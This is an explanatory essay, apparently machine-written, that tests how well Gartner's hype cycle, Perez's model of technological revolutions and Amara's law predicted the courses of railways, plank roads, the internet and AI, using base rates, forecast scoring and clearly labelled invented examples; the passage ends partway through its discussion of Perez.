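# How well hype-cycle models predicted the paths of railways, electricity, the internet and AI

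## What these models claim and how a claim can be scored

In the usual hype-cycle model, excitement about a new technology rises quickly, collapses when early products disappoint, and recovers as people learn what the technology is good for. Boom-bust models describe a similar rise and fall in investment and share prices. British railways and the internet are common examples of both, because each spread into daily life after its companies' shares had crashed. People now apply the same pattern to artificial intelligence (AI). According to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), technologists in Silicon Valley answered doubts about AI profits by citing the hype cycle, in which recovery follows a slump.

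### General purpose technologies

Economists call technologies on the scale of railways and electricity general purpose technologies. Businesses across most of the economy use such a technology, its makers keep improving it, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) took these three traits from earlier work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg for *General Purpose Technologies*, which compares electricity with computing in the United States. Electricity, for example, let factory owners give each machine its own motor and arrange the machines in the order of the work, and manufacturers went on to design refrigerators, washing machines and eventually computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so the category has no sharp boundary.

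Some definitions of general purpose technologies exclude railways because they have a single use, transport. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* includes them because that use matters to almost every industry. The paper also objects to defining these technologies by their effects on the whole economy. Lasers meet all the paper's criteria but caused no upheaval, because they fitted easily into existing shops and hospitals. If a definition admits only technologies that transformed the economy, no evidence could contradict the claim that such technologies transform the economy.

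Whether a technology is general purpose also becomes clear only late. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer plainly was not a general purpose technology in 1950 and plainly was one by 1990, but that every year between is open to argument. Some candidates never qualify, such as hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but which engineers could not make efficient enough for wide use.

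### The models and Amara's law

The best-known model, from the research firm Gartner, places technologies on a curve of expectations that runs from a trigger through a peak, a trough and a slope to a plateau. Gartner tells clients that the method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", so the curve is a forecast as well as a description. The economist Carlota Perez set out a longer sequence, in which a frenzy of investment ends in a crash, followed by a long period of wide use. Financial economists often use only share prices, measuring how far an industry's shares have risen and how often a collapse follows. A technology can fit one model and not another because Gartner's curve tracks opinion, Perez's sequence tracks investment and the technology's spread through the economy, and the price models track share prices.

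All three reflect Amara's law, the saying that people expect too much of a new technology at first and too little of it later. It is named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978 and quotes a similar maxim that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published in 1965. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara, thought the first version was older than 1978 and recalled that Amara regarded it as an observation, a rule of thumb.

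Amara's Law has a sensible explanation as a rule of thumb. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of technology, attributes the early disappointment to purchasing rules, staff training and settled routines, which slow a product's spread even when it works. The column attributes the later surprise to thousands of separate experiments by firms and users, whose combined result nobody could have planned.

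As a forecast, however, Amara's law cannot fail, because it doesn't specify how long the short run and the long run are, how to measure a technology's effect, or which technologies it covers. An invention that disappoints after ten years confirms the first half of the law. If it still disappoints after thirty, a believer can answer that the long run has not come yet. Ridley's newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* suggests that opinion is about right 15 years on, but its own example counts against that number. The column dates the internet from a 1984 novel about linked computers, and Ridley writes that 15 years later the vision looked overrated because the dotcom bubble had burst. A different starting date would make the example fit, and the rule allows any starting date.

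Lists of successes do not help test a claim. Likens and Goldhammer (2026), two PwC employees, write in *When Amara's Law meets horizon X* that the law held for almost half a century, and offer the internet as an example. The internet fits the law's second half, that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects. A fair test would also have to include technologies that disappointed and then vanished.

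### Three questions and four outcomes

Much of the confusion about booms comes from treating three questions as one: whether the technology lasted, whether investors lost money, and when each of these things happened. Four historical cases show that a technology's survival does not settle whether its investors lost money.

| | Investors gained | Investors lost |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology lasted** | British railways of the 1830s | British railways of the 1840s |
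| **The technology did not last** | Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia on disc | New York's plank roads |

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) collects evidence on British railway investment in the 1830s. Investors put up roughly 2% of Britain's yearly output in each of 1838 and 1839, during financial panics and a depression, and by the mid-1840s the railways were returning more than government bonds. A separate history by Odlyzko describes how the far larger mania of the 1840s produced a very useful national network but was a disaster for investors.

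Encarta is the least clear-cut of the four. Digitopoly describes it as the only commercially successful encyclopedia of its type. Microsoft withdrew it in 2009, after free online reference works had replaced it. The gain went to Microsoft, since nobody could buy shares in Encarta alone.

Plank roads were toll roads surfaced with timber. Majewski, Baer and Klein (1993), in *Responding to Relative Decline*, count more than 3,500 miles of them in New York, most of which the companies had abandoned or resurfaced with dirt or gravel by 1865. A local history, Albany Hilltowns' *The Old Albany and Schoharie Plank Road*, describes hard-earned dollars "trampled upon and slivered up" for poor dividends. Shareholders had also hoped for more trade and higher land values, which dividends don't measure, but the roads did not last long enough to deliver much of either.

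The measurement date can reverse the answer. Odlyzko follows one share in the London and South Western Railway, whose buyers paid in instalments as construction went on. In June 1835 an investor had paid £10 and could have sold for £5.50. By the end of 1843 the same investor, having taken up every new share on offer, had paid £95.50 and held shares worth £172. Elsewhere in those years, some owners paid other people to take their shares so that they could escape the remaining instalments. An observer in 1837 would have put the railways of the 1830s in the right-hand column of the table. Whether a technology "lasted" also depends on the date. The three-masted sailing ship carried world trade for centuries and has almost disappeared.

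People at the time could not easily tell the rows apart. In 1851 a contributor to *Hunt's Merchant Magazine* ranked the plank road with canals and railways as one of three permanent works of modern science.

### What a fair test needs

A prediction can be scored only if someone made it, with a date, before the outcome was known. The economist Paul Krugman did this in 1998, in a passage Ridley quotes, when he forecast that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered to the economy no more than the fax machine. Anyone could establish that he was wrong because he had given a year and a point of comparison.

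A test also needs a threshold, fixed in advance, for how large a boom must be. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, treat a bubble as a large boom that a crash then completely reverses. They found 394 months at which American share prices had risen by at least 50% over the previous three years. Within five years, prices lost the whole gain after 50 of those months and rose by another 50% after 144. When they required a doubling, only 65 months qualified, of which 10 were followed by a full reversal and 7 by another doubling. The choice of threshold therefore affects whether a boom looks like a good sign or a warning. Both sets of counts include overlapping periods, so they reflect only a handful of separate events.

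The sample has to include cases that don't fit the expected pattern, and most histories leave these out. Histories of technology focus on inventions that recovered, which makes recovery look certain, while histories of finance focus on crashes, which makes collapse look certain. Odlyzko notes that the 1989 edition of Charles Kindleberger's well-known *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* covered only expansions that ended in a financial crisis, and the profitable railway boom of the 1830s is missing from most standard works. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, counted every large boom in a century of world stock markets and found that a market that had doubled went on to lose the whole gain only about 10% of the time. This figure is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including the forgotten ones.

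Finally, scoring a forecaster requires counting errors. A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted, and a miss is an event that the forecaster did not predict. A false alarm is a warning that no event follows, such as a warning of a share-price crash that never comes. Early tornado forecasts show why all three matter. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing them for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page by Australian weather researchers, lists 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time but would have warned nobody. Tornadoes are rare, so the overall percentage mostly reflects quiet days. It is more useful to know that Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and that 72 of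 his 100 warnings were false.

### A curve that fits every famous case

In this invented example, 100 technologies each attracted great excitement in the same decade, and someone checked 30 years later what had become of them.

| Invented numbers | Came into lasting use | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumped after the excitement | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Never slumped | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

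A historian now writes a book about the ten most famous technologies of the decade, and all ten happen to come from the 14 that slumped and returned. Each went through excitement, collapse and lasting use, so the curve fits all ten cases.

An investor at the bottom of the slump has no such list. Following the curve, this investor would expect all 70 fallen technologies to recover. Of these, 14 do and 56 don't, so the forecast is right one time in five. The 20 technologies that lasted without a slump count as misses, because the curve doesn't include that path.

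Of all 100 technologies, 34 lasted, so one picked at random had a 34% chance of lasting, while one that had slumped had a 20% chance. In this invented decade, a slump was a sign that a technology was less likely to last, although every chapter of the book presents it as a stage on the way to success. The historian reported nothing false, but counted how many famous survivors had slumped, when the investor needed to know how many slumped technologies survived.

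The Economist estimated from Gartner's charts that perhaps a fifth of the technologies it traced went through the full cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover.

### Revenue, capex, depreciation and adoption

Investors judge a boom in progress from a few ordinary figures. Revenue is the money that customers pay a company over a period, before costs. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as track, power stations or data centres. A railway company pays for its track before it sells any tickets, so capex far above revenue is normal in the early years of construction and does not by itself show that investors will lose money.

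Depreciation connects an asset's expected life to its owner's reported profit. Accountants spread the asset's cost over the years they expect it to last and charge part of it against each year's revenue. In the simplest method, the yearly charge is the cost divided by the expected life, so a wrong estimate of that life makes the profit wrong too.

New York's plank roads are an example. The companies raised just under $1,900 per mile, and planking made up about 63% of the construction cost, or roughly $1,200. Promoters expected planks to last eight to twelve years. Over ten years, depreciation would be $120 per mile per year. The planks actually lasted four or five years, and over four and a half, depreciation is about $265. Suppose a road collected $200 per mile each year after paying its toll-keepers (an invented figure). Its owners would have believed they were making $80 per mile while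 they were losing $65. No one could have corrected the estimate from New York's own experience until the first roads had rotted. Construction there began in earnest in 1846, so that evidence would have started to arrive around 1850, and New Yorkers kept building until 1853.

The adoption rate is the share of possible users who use a technology at a given date, which is different from how fast that share is growing. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that electricity's spread through American factories had stopped accelerating by about 1905, although its share kept rising until about 1929. The adoption rate also depends on what the analyst counts. For electricity, they measured its share of factory horsepower, and for computing, the share of computers and software in all business equipment and buildings, so a given percentage does not mean the same thing in both cases.

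Companies usually report revenue and capex to shareholders within a year or so. They also report depreciation, but that is an estimate by managers who have an interest in the result. Adoption figures can take much longer to appear. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry. They found that year by drawing a straight line between figures for 1890 and 1900, using data that another economic historian had assembled in 1964.

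## Gartner's curve compared with what happened to the technologies on it

Each year, Gartner's analysts place technologies on a fixed curve and estimate how long each one needs to reach wide use. Gartner sells these judgements to clients before adoption figures are available, which can take years. A few researchers have checked the old charts against later events.

### How Gartner makes the chart

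The idea behind Gartner's curve came from Howard Fosdick, who published a graph in a small trade magazine, *Enterprise Systems Journal*, in 1992. According to Gerard, a system administrator who writes about technology hype, Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before a company's computing department can use it. Fosdick wanted to help those departments tell which technologies would flourish and which would fail. He did not assume that every technology would recover from its hype, and he admitted that he had not measured the pattern.

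Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had recently joined Gartner, adapted the graph for a 1995 report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Clients and colleagues liked it, and Gartner turned it into an annual chart. Fenn later described it as "really an observation", according to Marketoonist (2022), a business cartoon site. Gartner's curve has a single path that ends in success, so it leaves out Fosdick's question about which technologies would fail.

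*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives rough figures for the five stages. The trigger is a breakthrough, demonstration or announcement, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. At the peak, almost nobody uses the technology, and the products are expensive and awkward. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, for example, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. In the trough, press coverage turns hostile and suppliers merge or fail. Often well under 5% of the intended users have adopted the technology when the slope begins. The plateau begins at about 30% adoption, and the cycle ends there. Anyone with adoption data can check these percentages, but there is no unit for measuring disillusionment.

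*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains the curve's shape as the sum of two simpler curves. Excitement rises and falls in a bell shape, while the technology's maturity rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The invented scores below give three technologies the same burst of excitement but different rates of improvement.

| Invented scores | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
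|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement (all three) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Maturity, slow technology | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total, slow technology** | 20 | 65 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Maturity, quick technology | 5 | 30 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| **Total, quick technology** | 25 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Maturity, failed technology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, failed technology** | 20 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

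Only the slow technology follows Gartner's curve, peaking at 65 in year 2, dropping to 30 in year 3 and then climbing back to 50. The quick one never slumps. The failed one drops from 60 in year 2 to 20 in year 3 and never recovers, so a buyer who saw only the totals in those years would struggle to tell it from the slow one.

Gartner's analysts do not calculate a technology's position by adding its hype to its maturity, and there is no obvious common unit for the two. Linden and Fenn write that analysts agree on each position by consensus. Early in the cycle they rely mainly on how much hype a technology is getting, and later they give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption, so the left and right halves of the curve measure different things.

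The curve itself has no dates, since the horizontal axis in the 2003 version is maturity. Gartner separately labels each technology with how many years it expects the technology to take to reach the plateau. These labels range from less than two years to more than ten (SmartData Collective, 2012), and Gartner uses "obsolete before plateau" for technologies it expects never to get that far.

Linden and Fenn also sorted technologies by speed.

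| Speed | Years to cross the whole cycle | Signs to look for | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | 2 to 4 | High value, easy to use, runs on existing infrastructure | Instant messaging, text messages |
| Normal | 5 to 8 | Few obstacles | None given |
| Long-fuse | 10 to 20 | Needs new science, new infrastructure or scarce skills | Email, the internet |

Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough. Linden and Fenn concede that the most extreme of them are difficult to detect in advance, so an analyst may not know whether the curve applies to a new product.

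### Exceptions that cover almost any outcome

The 2003 account also includes "phoenix" technologies, which cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. Linden and Fenn's examples include artificial intelligence and biometrics. "Ghosts" work but attract too few buyers. Other technologies become extinct because a competitor overtakes them, shrink to a niche, or are absorbed into other products.

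Each category describes something that happens, but together they leave hardly any outcome that could count against the model. A technology that never slumps is fast-track, one that slumps for good is a ghost or extinct, and one that slumps twice is a phoenix. The categories would have predictive value only if analysts assigned them beforehand and kept to them.

Linden and Fenn list video on demand both among the long-fuse technologies that seem "perpetually emerging" and among the ghosts. This makes their classification hard to test. Households later took up video on demand in enormous numbers, which fits the first category, but its disappearance would have fit the second.

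The curve's timing failed more clearly for quantum computing. Linden and Fenn cite it as a long-fuse technology because it needed advances in basic science, and they give such technologies at most 20 years to reach the plateau. Quantum computing should therefore have reached it by 2023 at the latest, but far fewer than 30% of its intended users had adopted it by then.

### Tests against the charts and the news

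The earliest systematic test, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010), followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. Steinert and Leifer then checked three more closely: tidal power, solar panels, and integrated gasification combined cycle, a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. For each one, they compared Gartner's treatment with counts of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and internet searches, as a measure of user interest. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate each technology's position on the curve.

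That test covered only three technologies from one sector, and it used news and searches, which measure attention and don't directly show whether power companies were buying. Its seven years of charts are also too short a period to follow a slow-developing technology from start to finish. The study is the strongest evidence against Gartner's method of placing technologies on the curve, because Gartner's own analysts rely on hype in the early stages, so news counts should match its placements best there.

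In *The hype cycle model*, published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the research and searched Gartner's own technology databases for the cycle. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. Because the records are Gartner's own, the result is harder for it to dismiss as the product of a poorly chosen news archive. Dedehayir and Steinert suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing life-cycle models, without assuming that the three always occur together.

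Case studies also show that hype has no single standard shape. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that the pattern of hype varied a great deal among phone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. Three cases are too few to show how often a technology follows Gartner's path.

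Some researchers have tried to explain the curve instead of counting how often it occurs. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) offers a theoretical basis for it, supported by publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens. The fit is qualitative, and the diodes are one of many examples the researchers tried. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, links expectations, media coverage and technical progress, and expectations overshoot in its early runs. Such models show that ordinary feedback could create a hype cycle, but not how many real technologies go through one.

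A recovery of opinion may not mean that the technology has improved. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026), in *Mirage of maturity*, found that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern, including the recovery. Public opinion of a technology could therefore climb Gartner's slope while its usefulness did not improve, which is a reason to check adoption separately.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany examined every edition from 2000 to 2016 of Gartner's best-known chart, which covers emerging technologies in general. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he reports that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He found that few technologies went through a recognisable cycle and that Gartner's analysts had failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early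 on.

Mullany attributes the curve's good reputation partly to the famous technologies that survived and partly to people unconsciously remembering past predictions as better than they were. Some technologies on Gartner's charts did not follow the curve. Gerard points out that the smartphone, for example, appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

Mullany's method could make Gartner's record look worse than it was. The emerging-technologies chart has limited room, with only 25 entries in 2024, so analysts may drop a technology to free up space or because they have moved it to a specialised chart. Its absence therefore doesn't prove that it failed. But the chart missed the early stages of the smartphone, and limited space is a poor reason to leave out one of the most important products of the decade.

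In The Economist's 2024 count, about a fifth of technologies completed the cycle, and four in ten of those that fell into the trough recovered. This is the closest thing to a base rate for the whole cycle. The figures imply that about half of all technologies slumped (20% divided by 40%) and that about 30% slumped and never recovered. The other half never went through the trough, and The Economist notes that plenty of technology becomes widely used without a slump.

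These are rough estimates from charts that analysts drew by judgement, and they assume that every technology that climbs out of the trough reaches wide use. Even so, a share of about half conflicts with Linden and Fenn's statement that most technologies will "inevitably" go through enthusiasm and disillusionment.

### The e-business chart of 1999

Defenders of the curve often point to e-business, meaning companies that sold or operated over the internet. Gartner's 1999 chart showed e-business near the peak, with disillusionment still to come. Dot-com shares began to collapse in March 2000, and online business later became ordinary. Gartner published the chart before either event, so it deserves credit for predicting both the fall and the recovery.

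One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, however, because Gartner's method predicts a slump for every technology at the peak. By The Economist's figures, at least half of hyped technologies slump, so someone who always predicted a slump would be right at least half the time without knowing anything about e-business. As with Finley's tornado warnings, a proper score must also count the false alarms, which here would be the technologies that Gartner's analysts placed at the peak in the same years and that never slumped.

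Predicting the timing correctly would be more impressive than predicting only the direction. But Gartner usually gives the number of years until a technology reaches the plateau, while an investor in 1999 most needed to know the number of years until the trough. The curve also has no scale for share prices, so a reader could not have used it to work out how much money was at risk. E-business is also the example people would choose in hindsight, because its crash and recovery both became famous.

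### AI on the charts from 1995 to 2026

AI is a useful test of the curve because Gartner has charted parts of it for three decades. But it is also an awkward one, since AI, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe it, is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rise and fall.

Speech recognition appeared close to maturity on the first chart in 1995. Mullany cites it as a technology that seemed almost finished but took decades longer. Linden and Fenn's own report confirms part of the delay. In 2003 they put speech recognition in call centres on the slope, but speech recognition on desktop computers in the trough. Eight years had passed since the first chart, the longest a "normal" technology should need for the entire cycle, and the desktop version was further from the plateau than the 1995 position had suggested.

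Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without a programmer writing out the rules, shows how much a technology's place on the curve depends on the name used for it. It was on the 2016 chart of emerging technologies, and The Digital Speaker's *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (2016) treated it as a late addition. But Linden and Fenn had already described how machine learning and statistical regression merged in the 1990s into data mining, which companies were using long before 2016. The deep learning methods behind most recent AI also build on an older technology, neural networks, which Pitkäranta and Hyvönen note went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. An analyst who used the curve after one of the earlier slumps would have been right that neural networks would return, but could have been wrong about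 the date by decades.

The 2016 chart also placed "general purpose machine intelligence" at the trigger stage, more than ten years from the plateau. "More than ten years" has no upper limit, so the forecast can be wrong only if the technology reaches the plateau within ten years. That period ended in August 2026. Whether the forecast held depends on whether today's language models, which handle a very wide range of tasks, count as general purpose machine intelligence and whether they have reached the plateau. Gartner's analysts judge both points, so the company is assessing its own forecast.

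**Generative AI**, which produces text, images and other content, has the best-documented path. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports that it first appeared on the emerging-technologies chart in 2020. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, recalls that journalists began to receive a flood of pitches about two years later, in late summer 2022. Gartner's analysts placed generative AI at the peak in 2023, and Gartner (2024) announced in August 2024 that it had passed the peak.

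By 2025, generative AI was in the trough on Gartner's AI chart (BigDATAwire, 2025). Many corporate projects had stalled, and only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI. A news report carried by JikGuard (2025) gives the accompanying estimate as two to five years to the plateau, or between 2027 and 2030. Counting from 2020, generative AI would take seven to ten years to get there. That would make it a fairly slow normal technology or a fairly fast long-fuse one, but nobody can check the estimate until 2030.

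The current position is easier to check, and it fits Gartner's definitions badly. Gartner says that investment continues during the trough only if the surviving suppliers improve their products. In October 2026, however, Gartner (2026) reported that AI investment "remains strong" although the benefits were uneven. Linden and Fenn put adoption at the end of the trough at well under 5%. In a recent Gartner survey, 22% of organisations had spread AI successfully across several business units or put AI first in their approach. That figure covers all AI, so the share for generative AI alone could be lower, but spreading a technology across business units is a much stricter standard than adopting it. Companies may well have become less enthusiastic about AI in 2025, but neither investment nor adoption resembled the trough that Gartner had described.

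Gartner also placed related technologies at different stages on different charts in the same year. On the 2024 AI chart, Gartner (2024) had "intelligent applications", by then running on generative AI, climbing the slope, while generative AI was heading down towards the trough on the emerging-technologies chart. Linden and Fenn defend such differences by arguing that a technology can be further along in one use than in another. That is reasonable for a buyer with a particular use in mind, but it lets Gartner claim success whichever way the broad technology goes.

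Software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have had more than one round of enthusiasm. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote a 1996 article in which Nwana warned that information-based companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague conceded that the assumptions had been too high. By 2003 Linden and Fenn had classed agents as phoenixes, technologies expected to return. That prediction proved correct, but it gave no date, so no company could have planned around it.

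Agents came back with language models, and Gartner published its first separate chart for them in 2026. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* presents the chart as a way to see where progress is real and where expectations have run ahead. Gartner's 2026 survey found that 17% of enterprises had deployed agents and another 42% planned to within twelve months. If they all did, adoption would reach 59%, roughly twice the level at which Linden and Fenn's plateau begins. Plans often slip, and the survey counts an enterprise with one small deployment the same as one with a hundred large ones. Still, readers can check the 59% figure against actual adoption in 2027, which they cannot do with the position of a dot on the curve.

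### Advice to buyers still needs a forecast

Gartner presents the chart as help for companies deciding when to adopt a technology, given how much risk they can bear, so it can reply that it never meant the chart as a list of winners. Companies willing to take more risk might adopt early while others wait for proof, but none should buy because of publicity or quit because of bad press. Gartner has also become more open about failure. Gerard quotes a 2018 report that allows for an innovation that will "fail in the market or be overtaken by competing solutions".

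Part of this defence is sound. The advice not to buy a product just because it is fashionable doesn't depend on the shape of any curve, and neither does the reminder that unpopular technologies sometimes improve. Fosdick's original observation that publicity comes before usefulness is enough to support both.

The value of advice about when to act depends on how many technologies recover. Suppose a company can keep a trial of a technology in the trough going for £100,000, and will earn £200,000 if the technology recovers and nothing if it doesn't (invented figures). If recovery were certain, the company would gain £100,000. At The Economist's rate of four in ten, it would earn £80,000 on average, a loss of £20,000. The trial is worth continuing only if the chance of recovery is above one half, and the company can't judge that from the curve, which shows every technology recovering.

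The "years to plateau" labels are forecasts, and companies use them to set budgets. Gartner could show how accurate they are by publishing, for each label it has ever issued, how many technologies reached the plateau on time, late or never. The analysis behind each position is available mainly to people who pay, while everyone else sees the one-page picture. Hung LeHong, a Gartner analyst, told WHYY's *Believe the hype* that most buyers of the detailed $7,500 report were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds.

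Gartner has advised investors as well as adopters. Linden and Fenn told venture capitalists that the rise to the peak was a good time to invest and that the peak might be a time to sell. They suggested that later-stage investors might find the trough attractive, because shares in the suppliers were cheap by then. Those shares are a bargain only if the technology recovers and the supplier survives the mergers and failures that they describe in the same paragraph.

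## Perez's sequence of frenzy, crash and long deployment

Carlota Perez built her model around money, which Gartner's curve does not measure, and above all around who decides where it goes. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions. *On the Web*, her page of press cuttings, lists more than twenty articles and podcasts from 2025 and 2026 that draw on the model, several of them about an AI bubble.

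### From irruption to maturity

Perez distinguishes financial capital, which moves to wherever returns look highest, from production capital, which firms earn by selling things and reinvest in better products and new markets. Financiers decide most of the investment in the first half of a revolution, which she calls installation, and producers decide most of it in the second half, deployment. Wladawsky-Berger (2017) reports that she estimates each half lasts 20 to 30 years.

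Installation begins with a phase Perez calls irruption. The previous technological revolution has run out of new products and markets, so financiers who can no longer earn much from established firms back new entrepreneurs. Mass production had reached this point around 1970, and financiers moved money towards companies using the microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971.

Early successes then lead to a frenzy. Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, explains why investors at this stage think they face little risk. After years of experiment, engineers know what they can build, and investors mistake this technical certainty for commercial certainty. A canal company, for example, could be sure of joining two rivers without knowing whether enough boats would pay to use the canal. Investors also start buying shares to resell them instead of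 holding them for dividends.

During the frenzy, speculators fund infrastructure that patient investors would avoid. A network is of little use until it reaches most places, so it costs a great deal at the start and earns money slowly. Speculators accept this because they plan to sell their shares within months.

Perez calls the crash and its aftermath the turning point. Recession, losses and revelations of fraud anger the public, and politicians respond by restraining finance. This step depends on governments, so it can come late or fail.

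If it succeeds, the synergy phase follows. The infrastructure is in place, the surviving firms have bought up the weak ones, and businesses in every industry reorganise around the new technologies. Perez calls this a golden age because the gains spread widely. In the last phase, called maturity, improvements slow, profits shrink, and financiers look for the next revolution.

Perez argues that share prices stop reflecting profits in any bubble, but that in a major technology bubble investment also concentrates on the new technologies. American technology shares rose from 12% of the stock market's value in 1997 to 35% at the peak in 2000. In Britain, railway investment was about 7% of national income in 1847.

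An investor in 1999 could have followed the first of these figures daily. Nobody in 1847 had the second, which Perez took from estimates that economic historians published in the 1960s. She also doesn't say what level of concentration is a warning, so the investor in 1999 would still have had to guess whether 25% was too much.

### The five revolutions and their dates

Perez's 2009 table assigns each revolution a starting year, a crash and a golden age.

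| Revolution | Start | Crash | Years from start to crash | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised factories and canals | 1771 | 1793 | 22 | Great British Leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1847 | 18 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–93 | 15 to 18 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 | 21 | Boom after the Second World War |
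| Information and communications | 1971 | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29 and about 37 | "A sustainable global Knowledge Society boom?" |

Perez chose all five starting years in hindsight. Each marks an invention, such as Ford's Model T, whose importance became clear only after the industries around it had grown. The choice is also flexible, since Perez (2009) starts the fourth revolution with the Model T in 1908, while Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, starts it with Ford's assembly line in 1913. The book came out two years after the dot-com crash, so that crash was part of the evidence for the model and cannot also count as a successful prediction.

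In the first four rows of the table, the crash came 15 to 22 years after the revolution began. Someone in 1980 who knew this and had correctly picked 1971 as the start of the fifth revolution would have expected a crash between 1986 and 1993. American shares did crash in October 1987. Perez classes that crash as a precursor, a smaller boom and bust before the main one. The label is reasonable now, but in 1988 a reader using the model would have had good grounds for thinking that the turning point had come and that the golden age was next.

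The turning point varies even more in length. Perez dates the Victorian boom from about two years after the railway panic, and the post-war boom from 1945, 16 years after the crash of 1929. That range is of little use to an investor or minister planning for the end of a slump.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Perez describes her method as "experiments in regularity", in which she noticed something that might recur and then looked for it in the other revolutions. This is a sensible way to find a pattern, but the same five cases cannot then test it, and only four of them are complete. Roehner's review of the book recommends adding as many observations as possible. Perez also writes that changes in overall economic figures do not capture her surges, so weak growth in a supposed golden age would not count against the model.

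### One crash for each revolution

Only three of the table's five rows have a single crash. In the third revolution, London investors largely financed several bubbles in Argentina, Australia and elsewhere, so the main crashes came outside the table's core countries of Britain, the United States and Germany. The fifth revolution had two crashes, which Perez treats as one event in two stages. She argues that the boom of the 2000s continued the speculation of the internet mania, although it rested on cheap credit rather than a new technology.

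How well Perez's sequence fits depends heavily on which crashes one counts. Morck's *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021), a survey of four centuries of manias, includes British or international crashes in 1825, 1836–37, 1847–48, 1857, 1873 and 1893, most of which left new technology or transport networks behind. Perez's table has two entries for the same period. She allows for smaller booms before the main one, but nobody living through a crash can tell whether a larger one is still to come. The profitable British railway boom of the 1830s also does not fit her sequence.

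### The golden age that did not arrive

Perez's book came out just after the dot-com crash, so its implications for the following years can be tested. Its closing words, quoted at the top of her *Articles and Blogs* page, call a golden age of worldwide expansion "possible" and say it will take bold decisions to achieve. Perez named no year. In March 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur drew a firmer forecast from her work, writing that the golden age "has yet to come".

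By 2009 Perez had to explain why the crash of 2000 had not led to reform. She argued that it had not hurt enough people. The losses fell mainly on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate cuts kept the recession short. China and the former Soviet countries supplied new customers and cheap labour. In response to the scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress tightened the rules on company managers but not on the financial industry.

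Perez expected the much larger crisis of 2008 to finally bring the reforms that would start deployment. She wrote that there could be "little doubt" that it was "likely to follow the script", but added that the power of finance over politics might make resistance to reform unusually strong.

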